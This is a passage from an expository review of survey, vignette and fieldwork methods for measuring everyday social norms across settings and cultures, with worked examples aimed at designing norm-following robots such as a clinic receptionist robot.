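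People in different countries also use rating scales differently. Some favor the ends of the scale, and some tend to agree with whatever they read. Gelfand's team therefore subtracted each person's average answer over the whole survey from each of that person's answers. This corrects for someone who marks everything one step too high, but not for someone who spreads the same opinions over six steps where another person uses three. The team reports that the results were nearly the same without the adjustment, which is somewhat reassuring.

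Nationality accounted for 31% of the variation in people's overall constraint scores. Nations with high constraint also tended to score high on a separate questionnaire about the strength of their norms (r = 0.55). One sentence in the paper states the opposite relationship, but the statistics and the rest of the text support the positive correlation.

For eight of the situations, the team could compare American ratings with those from 1974, and the two sets of constraint scores correlated at 0.92. With so few situations, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.61 to 0.99. But only about half of the behaviors were the same, so the ranking of situations seems to hold even when many of the behaviors change.

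### More behaviors, one country

Eriksson and colleagues asked about many more behaviors in a single country. They kept Price and Bouffard's 15 situations and 0–9 scale but raised the number of behaviors to 37, adding some such as whistling, chewing gum and taking a selfie. No respondent could have judged all 555 combinations carefully, so most of the 555 Americans in the sample (the matching number is a coincidence) rated ten random behaviors in five random situations, which gave roughly 40 ratings per combination.

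Average ratings across the situations ranged from 0.71 for fighting to 7.70 for drinking water. The order of the behaviors hardly depended on who was rating them. Men's and women's averages for the 37 behaviors correlated at 0.98, and liberals' and conservatives' at 0.97. The choice of situations mattered somewhat more. When Eriksson and colleagues randomly split the 15 situations into two sets, the behaviors' averages in one set correlated with those in the other at between 0.83 and 0.92.

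These figures concern order only. If conservatives had rated every behavior a point lower than liberals, the correlation would have been just as high.

The limitation matters for the study's comparison with 1974. Fourteen behaviors appear in both surveys, and most were rated less appropriate in 2023, with the largest drops for fighting and arguing. The 1974 raters were students, while the 2023 raters were a broader group. Eriksson and colleagues reply that age and education made almost no difference to the pattern of ratings. This is a good defense of the finding that ratings for fighting and arguing fell more than the others, but a weaker defense of the general drop, which could also come from the 2023 raters being stricter about everything.

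Respondents also rated how loud, aggressive, space-consuming and pleasurable each behavior is, and an index of the four ratings accounted for 62% of the variation in average appropriateness. A designer could use these characteristics to make a first guess at how appropriate a behavior is when no matrix includes it. Loudness alone would be a poor guide, since laughing was among the loudest behaviors and also among the most acceptable.

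### Ninety societies and twenty years

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reports the results of the Global Study of Everyday Norms, probably the largest survey of this kind. Between July 2023 and May 2024, the researchers asked 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 behaviors in 10 situations. The behaviors were Gelfand's original 12 plus resting, shouting in anger and using a mobile phone. The situations, also Gelfand's, were a funeral, a library, a workplace, a job interview, a restaurant, a public park, a city sidewalk, a bus, the movies and a party.

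Respondents used the same six-point scale as Gelfand's, and the researchers recoded the answers to run from −2.5 to 2.5. The scale has no neutral point, so an average near 0 means that answers were mixed or only mildly for or against. Each respondent rated a random subset of the 150 combinations, about 33 on average, compared with the 180 that each of Gelfand's respondents rated.

Assigning random subsets leaves fewer ratings in each cell. An average cell holds about 5,560 ratings worldwide but only 54 within a single society, where some cells hold only one. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the mean of 54 ratings has a margin of error of about 0.4 either way. The worldwide figures are therefore precise, but the published number for eating on the bus in one country, for example, is approximate.

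The main result is that acts rated low in one society are mostly rated low in the others, and norms vary far more between situations than between societies. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, the researchers' own account, illustrates this by comparing rural Bangladesh to urban Australia. The sample doesn't support so strong a comparison, because at least 55% of the respondents were students, who may differ less between countries than other people do. The samples' answers about religion and issues such as divorce did track those from representative national surveys, but that check covers values, not the ratings in the 150 cells.

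This similarity is compatible with Gelfand's finding that nationality accounts for 31% of the variation in constraint, because Gelfand's figure is about how strict people are on average, while the similarity in the Global Study is largely about which acts rate higher than which others. Suppose that talking on a bus averages 0.8 in one country and −0.2 in another, and that every other cell is also one point lower in the second country. The cells would have the same order in both countries, but most people in the first would accept the conversation and a small majority in the second might not. A designer can probably reuse one country's order in another, but not the cutoff below which a rating counts as a prohibition.

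Societies also differ in which acts they are strict about, which a single tightness score would not show. The researchers measured "individualistic morality" with nine dilemmas, such as whether it is better to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. Scores ran from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden and accounted for 57% of the differences in societies' overall ratings. People in more individualistic societies were more permissive in general, especially about acts that respondents consider vulgar, but relatively strict about inconsiderate ones. For example, societies with stricter norms about talking at the movies tend to have looser norms about laughing in the park.

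The repeated items allowed a comparison with Gelfand's data, and the main analysis covered 22 societies. The table shows the eight behaviors whose ratings changed most, averaged over the ten situations.

| Behavior | Average change in rating | Societies in which the rating rose |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | 0.56 | 100% |
| Listening to music on headphones | 0.48 | 95.5% |
| Eating | 0.28 | 86.4% |
| Reading a newspaper | 0.20 | 90.9% |
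| Cursing | 0.09 | 59.1% |
| Laughing | −0.19 | 40.9% |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 13.6% |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 18.2% |

The paper's title is accurate but could mislead. In the main model, the general shift toward permissiveness is 0.03 on a scale that spans five points, while ratings of several behaviors shifted ten times as far in one direction or the other. The more useful finding is that the changes were small and most societies changed in the same way.

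The researchers had also predicted that people would become more tolerant of vulgar behavior, but the model showed that they became less tolerant. They suggest that people may now see vulgarity as harming others by offending them. Their examples of vulgar behavior are flirting and cursing, yet the appropriateness rating for cursing rose slightly. Two surveys twenty years apart can't show whether any of these changes was gradual.

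### Missing cells and inattentive respondents

A few collaborators had to remove questions to satisfy local ethics committees. The Saudi survey did not ask about kissing, and the Kuwaiti survey did not ask about kissing or flirting. The norms are probably strictest for these behaviors, so averaging the remaining ratings would make both societies look too permissive. If 13 behaviors average 0.3 and the two missing ones would each have averaged −2.0, the true average is (13 × 0.3 − 2 × 2.0)/15, or about 0. The researchers left societies with missing questions out of their main sample and obtained similar results when they included them. This supports the general conclusions, but anyone designing a robot for Kuwait would still lack ratings for kissing and flirting.

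Inattention is a larger problem. One item told respondents to tick two specific boxes to show that they were reading, and another asked them to promise to give their best answers. Only 15,599 of the 25,422 people passed both checks, and the pass rate varied widely between societies.

Random answers average 0 on this scale, so careless respondents pull every cell toward the middle. If 40% of a society's respondents answered at random, an act that the others rate at −2.0 would appear at −1.2. The society would look more tolerant of forbidden acts and less keen on welcome ones than it is. The researchers repeated their analyses using only people who had passed the trick question. Most of the results held, but a slight rise in tolerance for acts that are inconsiderate only in particular situations became a fall. Some of those who failed may have found the question puzzling but answered the rest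 with care.

### What the researcher's choices leave out

A setting's constraint score depends partly on which behaviors the researcher lists. In the small matrix above, the library's average is 0.25. Adding a row for reading a book, rated 2.5 in the library, raises the average to 1.0. Adding shouting instead, rated −2.5, lowers it to −0.67. A single row has less influence in a list of 12 or 15 varied behaviors, and the match between the 1974 and later American scores suggests that broad rankings of settings are fairly reliable, though the score for any one setting still reflects the choice of behaviors.

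The way researchers choose rows also leaves out many of the norms that a designer needs most. A full matrix requires behaviors that people can perform almost anywhere, which excludes returning a book to the shelf or waiting to be seated. Eriksson and colleagues also omitted clearly obligatory acts. But most of the common prescriptions in Malle and colleagues' listing study belonged to only one scene, so a fixed matrix provides little information about the duties that distinguish one setting from another.

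Some combinations are odd. Few people have ever wondered whether one may bargain at a funeral or sing in a job interview, but respondents still have to choose one of the six steps on the scale. Their answers may be guesses, or may reflect surprise more than disapproval. Such combinations are also of little use to a machine.

The short labels leave out details, which respondents fill in for themselves. "Argue" could mean a quiet disagreement between friends or a row with a stranger. In the American study, talking on the phone averaged 4.08 and fiddling with one's phone 5.12, while the Global Study has a single item for using a mobile phone. Gelfand's paper lists "listen to music", while the Global Study has "listen to music on headphones". The shorter label may only be an abbreviation, but if respondents saw that wording, part of the apparent rise in tolerance comes from specifying headphones.

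The labels also leave out the role, so a single number for talking in a classroom covers both the teacher and the students. The instructions don't name a community either. Gelfand's respondents read that the researchers wanted "your judgment", so the ratings are averages of personal opinions. Some other surveys instead pay people for matching what others answer.

### Forbidden, or merely strange

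In the American ratings, doing a jigsaw puzzle averaged 3.00 and cursing 3.08. The same respondents considered the puzzle one of the quietest and least aggressive of the 37 behaviors, so it probably scored low because few people would bring one to church or a football game, not because it disturbs people. Appropriateness ratings mix disapproval with surprise, and a robot that read both numbers as prohibitions would treat doing a puzzle like cursing. In the Global Study, the more common people thought an act was in a situation, the more appropriate they rated it (r = 0.84), as one would expect if respondents partly judge by what they are used to seeing.

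High ratings are also ambiguous, because the scale does not separate prescriptions from permissions. An applicant in a job interview is supposed to talk, while a visitor to a park may read a newspaper or not, but "extremely appropriate" describes both behaviors.

The Global Study partly solved the first of these problems. A random subset of respondents imagined someone who disapproves of an act in a given situation and chose that person's main objection. The options were that the act was vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense, that the problem was something else, or that no one would disapprove. People generally chose vulgarity for kissing in a job interview, inconsiderateness for laughing out loud in a library, and lack of sense for reading a newspaper at the movies. A designer could treat the first two acts as candidates for prohibition and simply not encourage the third.

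The answers also suggest how widely a rule applies. Whether people call an act vulgar depends mostly on the act itself, which accounts for all but 9% of the variation. The act leaves 60% of the variation unexplained for inconsiderateness and 79% for lack of sense. A designer might therefore use one rule about cursing across settings, but would have to work out rules about noise or taking up space for each setting.

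The reasons can't replace the missing operator, though. Each respondent chose one problem and did not say how serious it was, so people might merely frown on an inconsiderate act or might throw someone out for it. Each combination also received only about 326 answers, fewer than four per society. The researchers pooled these worldwide after checking that the more and the less individualistic halves of their sample gave similar reasons (correlations of 0.88 to 0.96). The data can therefore show that people in two countries rate the same act differently, but not whether they object to it for different reasons.

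## Judging scenarios whose details are varied

In a factorial vignette survey, the researcher systematically varies the details of a scenario and estimates how much each change affects people's judgments. For example, the survey can show whether people object to the noise of a mobile phone call on a bus, its length or the phone itself, which a single rating of phone use on a bus can't.

The sociologist Peter Rossi introduced the method in the 1970s. Guillermina Jasso, who worked with him, developed it into a way of estimating how each individual reaches a judgment, and Katrin Auspurg and Thomas Hinz wrote a 2015 textbook on it. Edgar Treischl and Tobias Wolbring reviewed 441 publications from 1982 to 2018, many of them on crime, health care and work. Their review appeared in the journal issue *Vignette Analysis* (2022), edited by Verneuer-Emre, Eifler and Dülmer.

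### Why vary the details

Whether someone may take a phone call in a clinic waiting room depends on how loudly they talk, who else is there and what the call is about. Respondents can usually name such conditions, but they are much worse at saying how the conditions combine. For example, someone may say that noise and emergencies both matter, but not know how loud a call can get before an emergency no longer excuses it.

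In Rossi's method, respondents judge whole cases, as they do every day, and the researcher infers how much each detail counts from the pattern of their answers instead of asking them directly. Weijters, Davidov and Baumgartner, in *Analyzing factorial survey data with structural equation models*, describe the result as a set of weights, one for each level of each attribute.

Watching a real waiting room wouldn't give the same weights, because details tend to occur together there. Emergency calls tend to be loud, so an observer who saw people put up with one could not tell whether they excused the noise because of the emergency or didn't mind the noise. In a vignette survey, the researcher can make emergency calls loud exactly as often as idle chats. The researcher also assigns the versions to respondents at random, so systematic differences in the ratings come from the details, even if the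 respondents are not a random sample of the public. The weights may still not hold for people unlike the respondents, and Treischl and Wolbring found that about 53% of the studies in their review used non-random samples.

The scenarios can be ordinary, like one Karl-Dieter Opp wrote in 2002 for a study of norms against smoking. A Mr. Müller stops for a beer at a top-class restaurant where smoking is prohibited and nobody else is smoking. He smokes more than a pack a day, and he smokes for most of his visit. In other versions, Opp changed details like these to see which ones made respondents object.

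### A clinic waiting room in 24 versions

Suppose a clinic wants to know when phone calls are acceptable in its waiting room, so that a robot receptionist can decide when to intervene. A researcher picks four details to vary. Each detail is called a dimension, and its possible values are called levels.

| Dimension | Levels |
|---|---|
| Volume | Quiet, loud |
| Reason for the call | Chat with a friend, arranging a lift home, family emergency |
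| Others waiting | Nobody, several people |
| Caller | Patient, member of staff |

The levels combine into 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 scenarios. One of them reads: "Several people are sitting in a clinic waiting room. A patient's phone rings, and she talks loudly to her brother about a family emergency. How appropriate is this, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate)?"

The researcher then fits an equation in which each detail adds to or subtracts from a baseline. Here the baseline is a patient chatting quietly in an otherwise empty room. For the rating Y that respondent i gives to scenario j, the equation is:

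Yᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁Loudᵢⱼ + β₂Othersᵢⱼ + β₃(Loudᵢⱼ × Othersᵢⱼ) + β₄Emergencyᵢⱼ + β₅Liftᵢⱼ + β₆Staffᵢⱼ + uᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Each named variable is 1 if the scenario has that detail and 0 if it doesn't. The β₃ term is an interaction, an extra effect that appears only when the call is loud and other people are waiting. The term uᵢ is respondent i's general leniency or strictness, and eᵢⱼ is whatever the other terms don't explain.

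Suppose the survey produces a baseline rating of 6, with weights of −2.5 for a loud call, −1 for others waiting, a further −1 for a loud call with others waiting, and +2 for an emergency. Arranging a lift and being a member of staff make no difference, so both have a weight of 0. A quiet chat with others waiting then scores 6 − 1 = 5. A loud chat with others waiting scores 6 − 2.5 − 1 − 1 = 1.5, and a loud emergency call with others waiting scores 6 − 2.5 − 1 − 1 + 2 = 3.5. The table gives the predicted rating for every combination, and each figure applies to both patients and staff.

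| Call | Nobody else waiting | Others waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet, chat or lift | 6 | 5 |
| Quiet, emergency | 8 | 7 |
| Loud, chat or lift | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Loud, emergency | 5.5 | 3.5 |

If the clinic counts anything below the middle of the scale (4.5) as prohibited, a loud emergency call is acceptable in an empty room but not in a full one. With a cutoff of 3, it would be acceptable everywhere. A free-list might produce "no loud calls" and "emergencies are fine", which conflict when an emergency call is loud, the case where the robot needs guidance.

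The 24 predictions average 4.67, close to the middle of the scale, but they range from 1.5 to 8. A survey that asked only about "talking on the phone in a clinic waiting room" might have produced a similar number, and a designer could have mistaken it for a sign that nobody much minds.

### Many ratings from each person

The equation uses all the ratings to estimate the effect of each detail. If 200 people each rate 12 of the 24 scenarios, each scenario gets only 100 ratings, but 1,200 ratings are of loud calls and 1,200 of quiet ones. With a standard deviation of 2 between individual ratings, the standard error is about 0.28 for the difference between two single scenarios and about 0.08 for the difference between all the loud calls and all the quiet ones.

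These figures are calculated as if the 2,400 ratings were independent, which they aren't. A respondent who hates phones will give twelve low ratings, which are closer to one opinion than to twelve. To account for this, the term uᵢ gives each person their own baseline. A model with such a term is called multilevel because it has one level for scenarios and another for the people who rate them. If differences between people account for 30% of the variation, 12 ratings per person inflate the variance of the estimated average baseline by a factor of 1 + 11 × 0.3 = 4.3, so the 2,400 ratings estimate it only as precisely as about 560 independent ratings would. The comparison of loud and quiet calls is affected much less because every respondent rates both, so their general strictness cancels out.

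Among studies published from 2000 to 2004 in which each person rated several scenarios, Treischl and Wolbring found that 46% used ordinary regression, which treats a person's ratings as independent of one another. By 2015–2018, that share had fallen to 5%.

People may also differ in the weight they give each detail. An average of −2.5 for loudness could mean that everyone takes off two and a half points, or that half the respondents take off five and the rest take off nothing. Only the first looks like a norm shared by enough members of the community. Jasso (2006), in *Factorial Survey Methods for Studying Beliefs and Judgments*, therefore estimates a separate equation for each respondent and then studies how the equations vary. A multilevel model expresses the same idea with a random slope, replacing β₁ with β₁ + vᵢ, where vᵢ is the difference between respondent i's weight for loudness and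 the average.

### Using only some of the combinations

A set of 24 scenarios is small, but seven dimensions with four levels each produce 16,384 combinations, so researchers have to choose a fraction of them. A careless choice can make the analysis show weights that don't exist. Suppose the clinic's researcher wants only half of the scenarios and keeps the combinations in the pattern below, each with all three reasons for the call. The predicted ratings are for a chat.

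| Volume | Others waiting | Caller | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Nobody | Patient | 6 |
| Quiet | Several people | Staff | 5 |
| Loud | Nobody | Staff | 3.5 |
| Loud | Several people | Patient | 1.5 |

Every level of each detail appears equally often with every level of the others in this selection. The staff calls still average 4.25 and the patients' calls 3.75, although the caller's role has no effect. The half-point difference comes from the interaction between loudness and company, which a researcher can't separate from the caller's role using this selection. A researcher who fitted an equation without interactions would wrongly conclude that people give staff half a point of extra latitude.

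The researcher can fix this by giving these 12 scenarios to a random half of the respondents and the other 12 to the rest. Researchers call such sets decks. In the second deck, the patients' calls average 4.25 and the staff calls 3.75, so the two errors cancel when the researcher analyzes the decks together. The researcher can then distinguish every effect from a difference between the two groups of people except the three-way interaction of volume, company and role, which is usually a small loss.

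For larger surveys, researchers draw scenarios at random or have a computer search for a selection that keeps the details as uncorrelated and evenly represented as possible (a D-optimal design). A large random sample works well, but in a small one the effects of different details can be confounded by chance. Treischl and Wolbring report that the share of studies using random draws fell from 71% in 2000–2004 to 25% after 2014, partly because more researchers used every combination of details. They also criticize the growing number of articles that do not report how the scenarios were chosen. In the same issue, Julia Kleinewiese recommends designs in which no single effect or two-way interaction is confounded with another.

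### Norms that change direction

In *Probing the Character of Norms*, Jasso and Opp (1997) applied the method to the norms of political action in Leipzig in 1993. The city had been a center of the protests against the East German government four years earlier, so its residents had more reason than most people to have thought about when one ought to protest. Jasso and Opp set out to measure four properties of a norm. Polarity is whether it prescribes an act, prohibits it, or does one or the other depending on the circumstances, which they call bipolar. Conditionality is whether it holds under all circumstances, intensity is how strongly individuals hold it, and consensus is how widely members of the society share it.

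Fitting a separate equation for each person makes all four measurable. If none of the details affects a person's judgments, that person's norm is unconditional. If the predicted judgments range from "should" in some scenarios to "should not" in others, the norm is bipolar.

Over two thirds of the norms that Jasso and Opp measured were bipolar and almost 23% were prescriptive, so at most about one in ten were purely prohibitive. But the prohibitions were stronger than the prescriptions. Respondents disagreed about what the norms were. Some held unconditional norms, some held conditional ones and some held none.

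The high share of bipolar norms is the best evidence here for varying the details. If a person thinks one ought to join a protest in some circumstances and stay away in others, a single question about "taking part in a protest" may produce an answer near the middle of the scale, which looks like a permission. It is unclear how far this result extends to libraries and clinics, because political action is contentious and most people probably hold an unconditional, or nearly unconditional, norm against shouting in a library.

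### Information flows in universities and smart homes

Privacy researchers have used scenarios with varied details on a much larger scale. They rely on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, in which privacy depends on whether a flow of information fits the norms of its context. The theory describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, its subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the condition under which it is passed on. Each combination of these five parts becomes a question, so a computer can generate the whole questionnaire from lists of options for each.

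In *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms*, Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016) varied the details of scenarios about sharing information at universities. One question asked whether a professor may share a student's attendance record with the department chair if the student is doing badly. The variations produced about 28,000 questions, which they cut to 1,411 by removing combinations that made no sense. They split these into 15 surveys and recruited 451 people aged 18 to 26 who were studying or had recently graduated in the United States. Each person answered 88 or 89 questions with yes, no or one of three versions of "does not make sense", so each question got about 30 answers.

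A simple majority of respondents approved 315 of the 1,411 flows, and a two-thirds majority approved 115. The researchers also counted how often each person's answers differed from the rules that each approval threshold produced, and found the least disagreement with thresholds between 40% and 60%. *Learning Privacy Expectations by Crowdsourcing Contextual Informational Norms*, a summary by one of the researchers, reports that respondents strongly approved of a professor giving a graduate school a student's attendance record with the student's permission. They strongly opposed a teaching assistant telling classmates the grades of a student who was doing badly.

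The researchers then used a theorem prover, a program that checks logical consequences, to look for conflicts among the majority's answers. The approved rules did not block 138 of the 1,096 flows that lacked majority approval. For example, most respondents approved of professors giving a student's test result to a teaching assistant but not to other students, and a teaching assistant may also be a student. When the researchers assumed that nobody holds two roles, the conflicts disappeared. A survey that varies roles one at a time will miss such cases unless someone includes them on purpose.

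The program also found chains through which information could reach someone the first sender was not allowed to tell directly. With the two-thirds threshold, a teaching assistant could report a struggling student's attendance to the professor, and the professor could report it to the department chair, but only 17% of respondents accepted the assistant reporting it to the chair directly. The researchers treat this as a possible violation of people's expectations. The arrangement may also be sensible, if respondents wanted the professor to decide what reaches the chair.

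In *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (2018), Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues applied the same theory to internet-connected household devices. They combined eight devices, eight recipients, nine types of information and twelve conditions, plus a version with no condition. Removing implausible pairings, such as a refrigerator that reports its owner's heart rate, left 3,840 information flows. The survey cost $2,800 and took less than six hours, and 1,731 of the 2,000 American respondents passed an attention check. Each was assigned one device and one type of information, and rated about 80 flows from −2 (completely unacceptable) to 2 (completely acceptable).

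Ratings depended heavily on the condition. The average rating was positive for every recipient if the owner had consented (0.58 to 1.38) and negative for every recipient if the purpose was advertising (−1.51 to −1.24). In an emergency, respondents on average accepted every recipient except government intelligence agencies, a difference that an overall average for emergencies would hide. Ratings also depended on the combination of device and information. Sending out data on eating habits scored −0.35 for a refrigerator and between −0.73 and −0.53 for the other devices.

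Apthorpe and colleagues compared averages and tested pairs of flows instead of fitting a regression, and suggested that others could use multilevel models on such data. Neither study varied the subject, who was always the student in the first and the device's owner in the second, so the results do not cover a child or a guest whose voice the owner's device records.

### A household robot in two countries

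Some researchers specify the possible responses as well as the scenario. Li, Milani and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptions of Domestic Robots’ Normative Behavior Across Cultures*, wrote 15 situations in which a household robot has to choose between two or three actions, each of which stands for a norm. In one, the owner is hosting a dinner and the robot overhears that a guest may be allergic to an ingredient. It can interrupt the conversation and tell everyone (safety), tell only the owner (consideration), or do nothing (table manners). The researchers made eight versions by varying whether the allergy was slight or severe, whether the guests were friends or family, and whether the owner or the robot was serving the dish. Each respondent saw one version, chosen at random.

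Respondents rated each option from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so they could endorse two options or reject all of them. After removing unfinished or careless answers, Li and colleagues had 301 respondents in the United States and 435 in China.

| Situation and option | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Guest's allergy: do nothing | 1.66 | 4.21 |
| Guest's allergy: tell everyone | 4.49 | 3.56 |
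| Emergency while the owner is in the bathroom: go straight in | 5.35 | 4.56 |
| Emergency while the owner is in the bathroom: knock first | 4.32 | 4.79 |
| Judging someone's outfit: be honest | 5.40 | 4.69 |
| Judging someone's outfit: be tactful | 3.94 | 5.14 |

Chinese and American respondents both preferred that the robot tell only the owner about the allergy. Varying the details changed some answers. People were more willing to let the robot barge into the bathroom for a fire than for a burst pipe. Chinese respondents rated honesty about an outfit at 5.61 if the wearer was a stranger and 4.20 if the wearer was a friend. The relationship made no significant difference to American respondents.

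Some of the gap between the countries may come from how people use the scale. Li and colleagues report both national averages for ten options, and the Chinese average is nearer to the middle of the scale in seven of them. That could explain differences in strength between the two countries, but not the outfit question, where they prefer different options. The Chinese sample was also younger (an average age of 31, against 41 in the United States) and had a smaller share of men (36% against 49%).

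Another problem is that each option combines an act with a reason. When someone walks toward the robot on the wrong side of a hallway, two of the three options have the robot move out of the way, one to keep the person safe and the other to accommodate them. A respondent who thinks the robot should move has to rate the same act twice. The ratings usefully show which justification people prefer, but a designer who only needs to know what the robot should do would learn just as much from a single option for moving.

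### What distorts the weights, and the remedies

Varying a detail from one scenario to the next draws respondents' attention to it. A respondent who reads about twelve phone calls, half of them loud, will notice that the researcher is interested in loudness and may give it more weight than they would in a real waiting room. This effect may have influenced Apthorpe and colleagues' results. Each respondent saw many recipients and conditions but only one device and type of information, so they could compare only recipients and conditions. Average ratings ranged from −1.53 to 1.38 across pairs of recipient and condition but only from −0.87 to −0.23 across pairs of device and information. Given the survey's design, this difference may not mean that people care more about who gets the data, and on what terms, than about what the data are.

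The surest remedy is to show each person a single version, as Li and colleagues did for each of their situations, but the clinic survey would then need 2,400 people instead of 200 to get 100 ratings per scenario. Treischl and Wolbring found that 86% of studies gave each person several scenarios. An easier check is to analyze everyone's first rating separately and see whether the weights are similar. Apthorpe and colleagues began every survey with the flows that had no condition attached, so that the conditions could not influence those answers.

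The equation has no term for details that the researcher leaves out, so the clinic survey will not show whether it matters that the waiting room has a sign forbidding phones or that the caller is hard of hearing. Respondents also fill in missing details. Some may assume that a loud caller is rude in general, in which case the weight for loudness will include their dislike of rude people. In Apthorpe and colleagues' survey, one respondent pointed out that a customer can consent by ticking a box on an unread privacy policy. Respondents rated "if its privacy policy permits it" far lower than the owner's consent, so most probably had a more deliberate kind of consent in mind.

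Treischl and Wolbring describe three remedies that Allan Dafoe and colleagues tested in 2018. Telling respondents to think of an abstract case did not help. Stating the background details helped, but only for the details stated. Telling respondents that chance had produced the circumstance worked best. In the clinic, this last remedy would suit the number of people waiting, which is often a matter of chance. It would suit loudness less well, since it is easier to forgive someone who is loud by accident, for instance because of a bad connection.

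Using every combination of details can produce absurd cases, such as a professor who never finished school, which may lead respondents to stop taking the survey seriously. But if these cases are removed, the details no longer vary independently. Apthorpe and colleagues kept only 48 of 72 possible pairings of device and information, so the average for a device partly reflects the kinds of information it could plausibly send.

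Shvartzshnaider and colleagues let respondents flag questions that made no sense, which is a good safeguard, but they included those answers in the total when they calculated approval. If 45% of respondents approve a flow, 15% reject it and 40% say the question makes no sense, the flow fails to reach a majority, although three quarters of those with an opinion accepted it. Reporting such flows separately would be better.

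Order and fatigue affect the ratings too. The average study in the review gave each person nine scenarios, and one gave 110. In the university survey, people answered about 88 questions in about 14 minutes, or less than ten seconds each. At that speed, respondents may look for one familiar detail and ignore the rest, which would exaggerate that detail's weight. Auspurg and Annette Jäckle found that the order of the details can influence answers when there are as many as twelve, though other researchers have found little or no effect. The usual advice is to vary about seven details, and to vary the order of both the details and the scenarios across respondents.

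The position of a scenario in the deck also matters because someone who gives the first acceptable call a 9 has no higher rating left for a better one. Sauer, Auspurg and Hinz (2020), in *Designing Multi-Factorial Survey Experiments*, had 408 students rate decks of 20 scenarios, and showed some students the extreme cases first so that they would know the range before judging the rest. In the clinic survey, that would mean starting with a quiet emergency call in an empty room and a loud chat in a full one.

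## Interviews, observation and workshops in place of surveys

People usually answer free-list, rating and vignette questions away from the setting being studied, often at a screen. Ethnographers, researchers who study robots in workplaces, and participatory designers (who develop a technology together with its future users) object that this separates norms from the places where people apply them. They prefer to watch people in the setting, talk with them at length, or have them write the rules together.

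### The case for not surveying

Much of what people know about a setting's norms is skill in reading a situation. A nurse can often tell from a colleague's posture whether it's a good time to interrupt. If a survey asks her for the rule, she may write "don't interrupt unless it matters", which is true but of little use to a robot, because the robot would still need to know what matters and when. An observer who spends a week on the ward can record which interruptions her colleagues accept.

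One name, such as "hospital", can also cover several places with different norms. An ethnographer would observe where behavior changes, and might find that the boundary lies between two wards on the same floor.

People form norms for a new thing only once they have to deal with it, so a survey done beforehand can't record those norms. For *Ripple Effects of an Embedded Social Agent*, Lee, Kiesler and colleagues (2012) ran a snack delivery service with a robot in a workplace for four months. Employees became polite to the robot and protective of it, and some became jealous. In *Välkky's voyage on to a hospital ward*, Nettleton, Brown and colleagues (2024) followed a teleoperated care robot onto a working neurological ward in Finland and describe an "emergent robocentric nursing care", a way of nursing centered on the robot.

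Online panels also miss many of the people concerned. They include few residents of care homes, and even a large panel is unlikely to include the night staff of a particular ward. The designers of the home-care robot in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* therefore worked with potential users and their caretakers at an Alzheimer's center in Barcelona to choose the robot's two tasks, helping to cook pasta and calling for help in an emergency.

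Participatory designers add the political argument that people who have to live with a robot's rules should have a say in them, whatever a panel of strangers thinks. In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) treat dialogue with the people affected as the basis of a procedure's legitimacy, even when the dialogue doesn't produce agreement.

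Some of these arguments don't count against surveys in particular. Purzycki and colleagues collected free-lists from Hadza foragers, and a researcher could give a rating scale to a ward's night staff. The point about new norms applies equally to interviews held before the robot arrives. The argument about boundaries is harder to answer, because a survey designer can plan a comparison of two wards only if they already suspect that the wards differ.

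### One delivery robot on two kinds of ward

The standard example of such a boundary comes from Mutlu and Forlizzi's *Robots in organizations* (2008), which used ethnographic data from a hospital with an autonomous delivery robot. Bakadesuyo's blog post about the research, *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, describes the robot as a box-like machine called TUG that navigates corridors and elevators and tells people when it has arrived.

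Staff in the post-partum units, which care for women after childbirth, made the robot part of their work and social life. In the medical units, it disrupted work and staff resisted it. The blog post quotes a worker on the post-natal ward who called the robot "my buddy", while people on the oncology ward found it extremely annoying, partly because it couldn't detect whether it had come at a good time.

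Mutlu and Forlizzi trace the difference to the patients, whose needs led to different workflows, goals, social relations and uses of space. Medical staff had little tolerance for interruptions and saw a mismatch between what the robot required of them and how much it helped them. Traffic and clutter in its path also caused breakdowns. In *A robot as a co-worker?*, a summary of the study, Boinot adds that critical situations were rarer on the post-natal unit and that workers there had fewer tasks to do at once. A maintenance worker who did not have to move patients was always there to load linen onto the robot.

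A set of norms for this hospital would therefore need two entries for the same act, one allowing the robot to announce its arrival on a post-partum unit and one forbidding it to do so on a medical unit while staff are busy with a patient. These entries go further than Mutlu and Forlizzi, who drew design guidelines from their findings. Some of the annoyance may also have had nothing to do with norms, since people get annoyed with a slow elevator without thinking that it has broken a rule. An interviewer could check by asking whether staff would object to a human porter who did the same thing. If they would, the robot is breaking a norm that the ward already had.

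The units differed in patients, pace and clutter, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most. A vignette survey could vary each of these separately, once fieldwork had shown that interruptions and clutter were worth varying.

### Interviews that start from an incident

A semi-structured interview has a fixed list of topics, but the interviewer is free to follow up whatever comes. For norms, it helps to ask about a particular event, because people remember an event together with its place, the people involved and their reactions. A request for rules in general tends to bring slogans. An interviewer might proceed like this:

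1. Choose people by their position in the setting, so that the sample covers every role.
2. Ask each person to describe an ordinary day, which supplies the vocabulary for the later questions.
3. Ask for a recent breach or awkward moment, such as "When did someone last do something here that they shouldn't have?" or "When did you last have to apologize to a patient?"
4. Reconstruct the event: what happened just before, who noticed, what they said or did, and what the person should have done instead.
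5. Change one detail at a time, for example by asking whether it would have been all right at night, or if a doctor had done it.

Suppose a care worker tells an interviewer about scolding a temporary nurse who walked into a resident's room without knocking. When the interviewer asks more, the care worker explains that staff knock and wait for an answer during the day, but open the door quietly at night because a knock would wake the resident. The interviewer now has a role, an action, a condition, an exception and a sanction.

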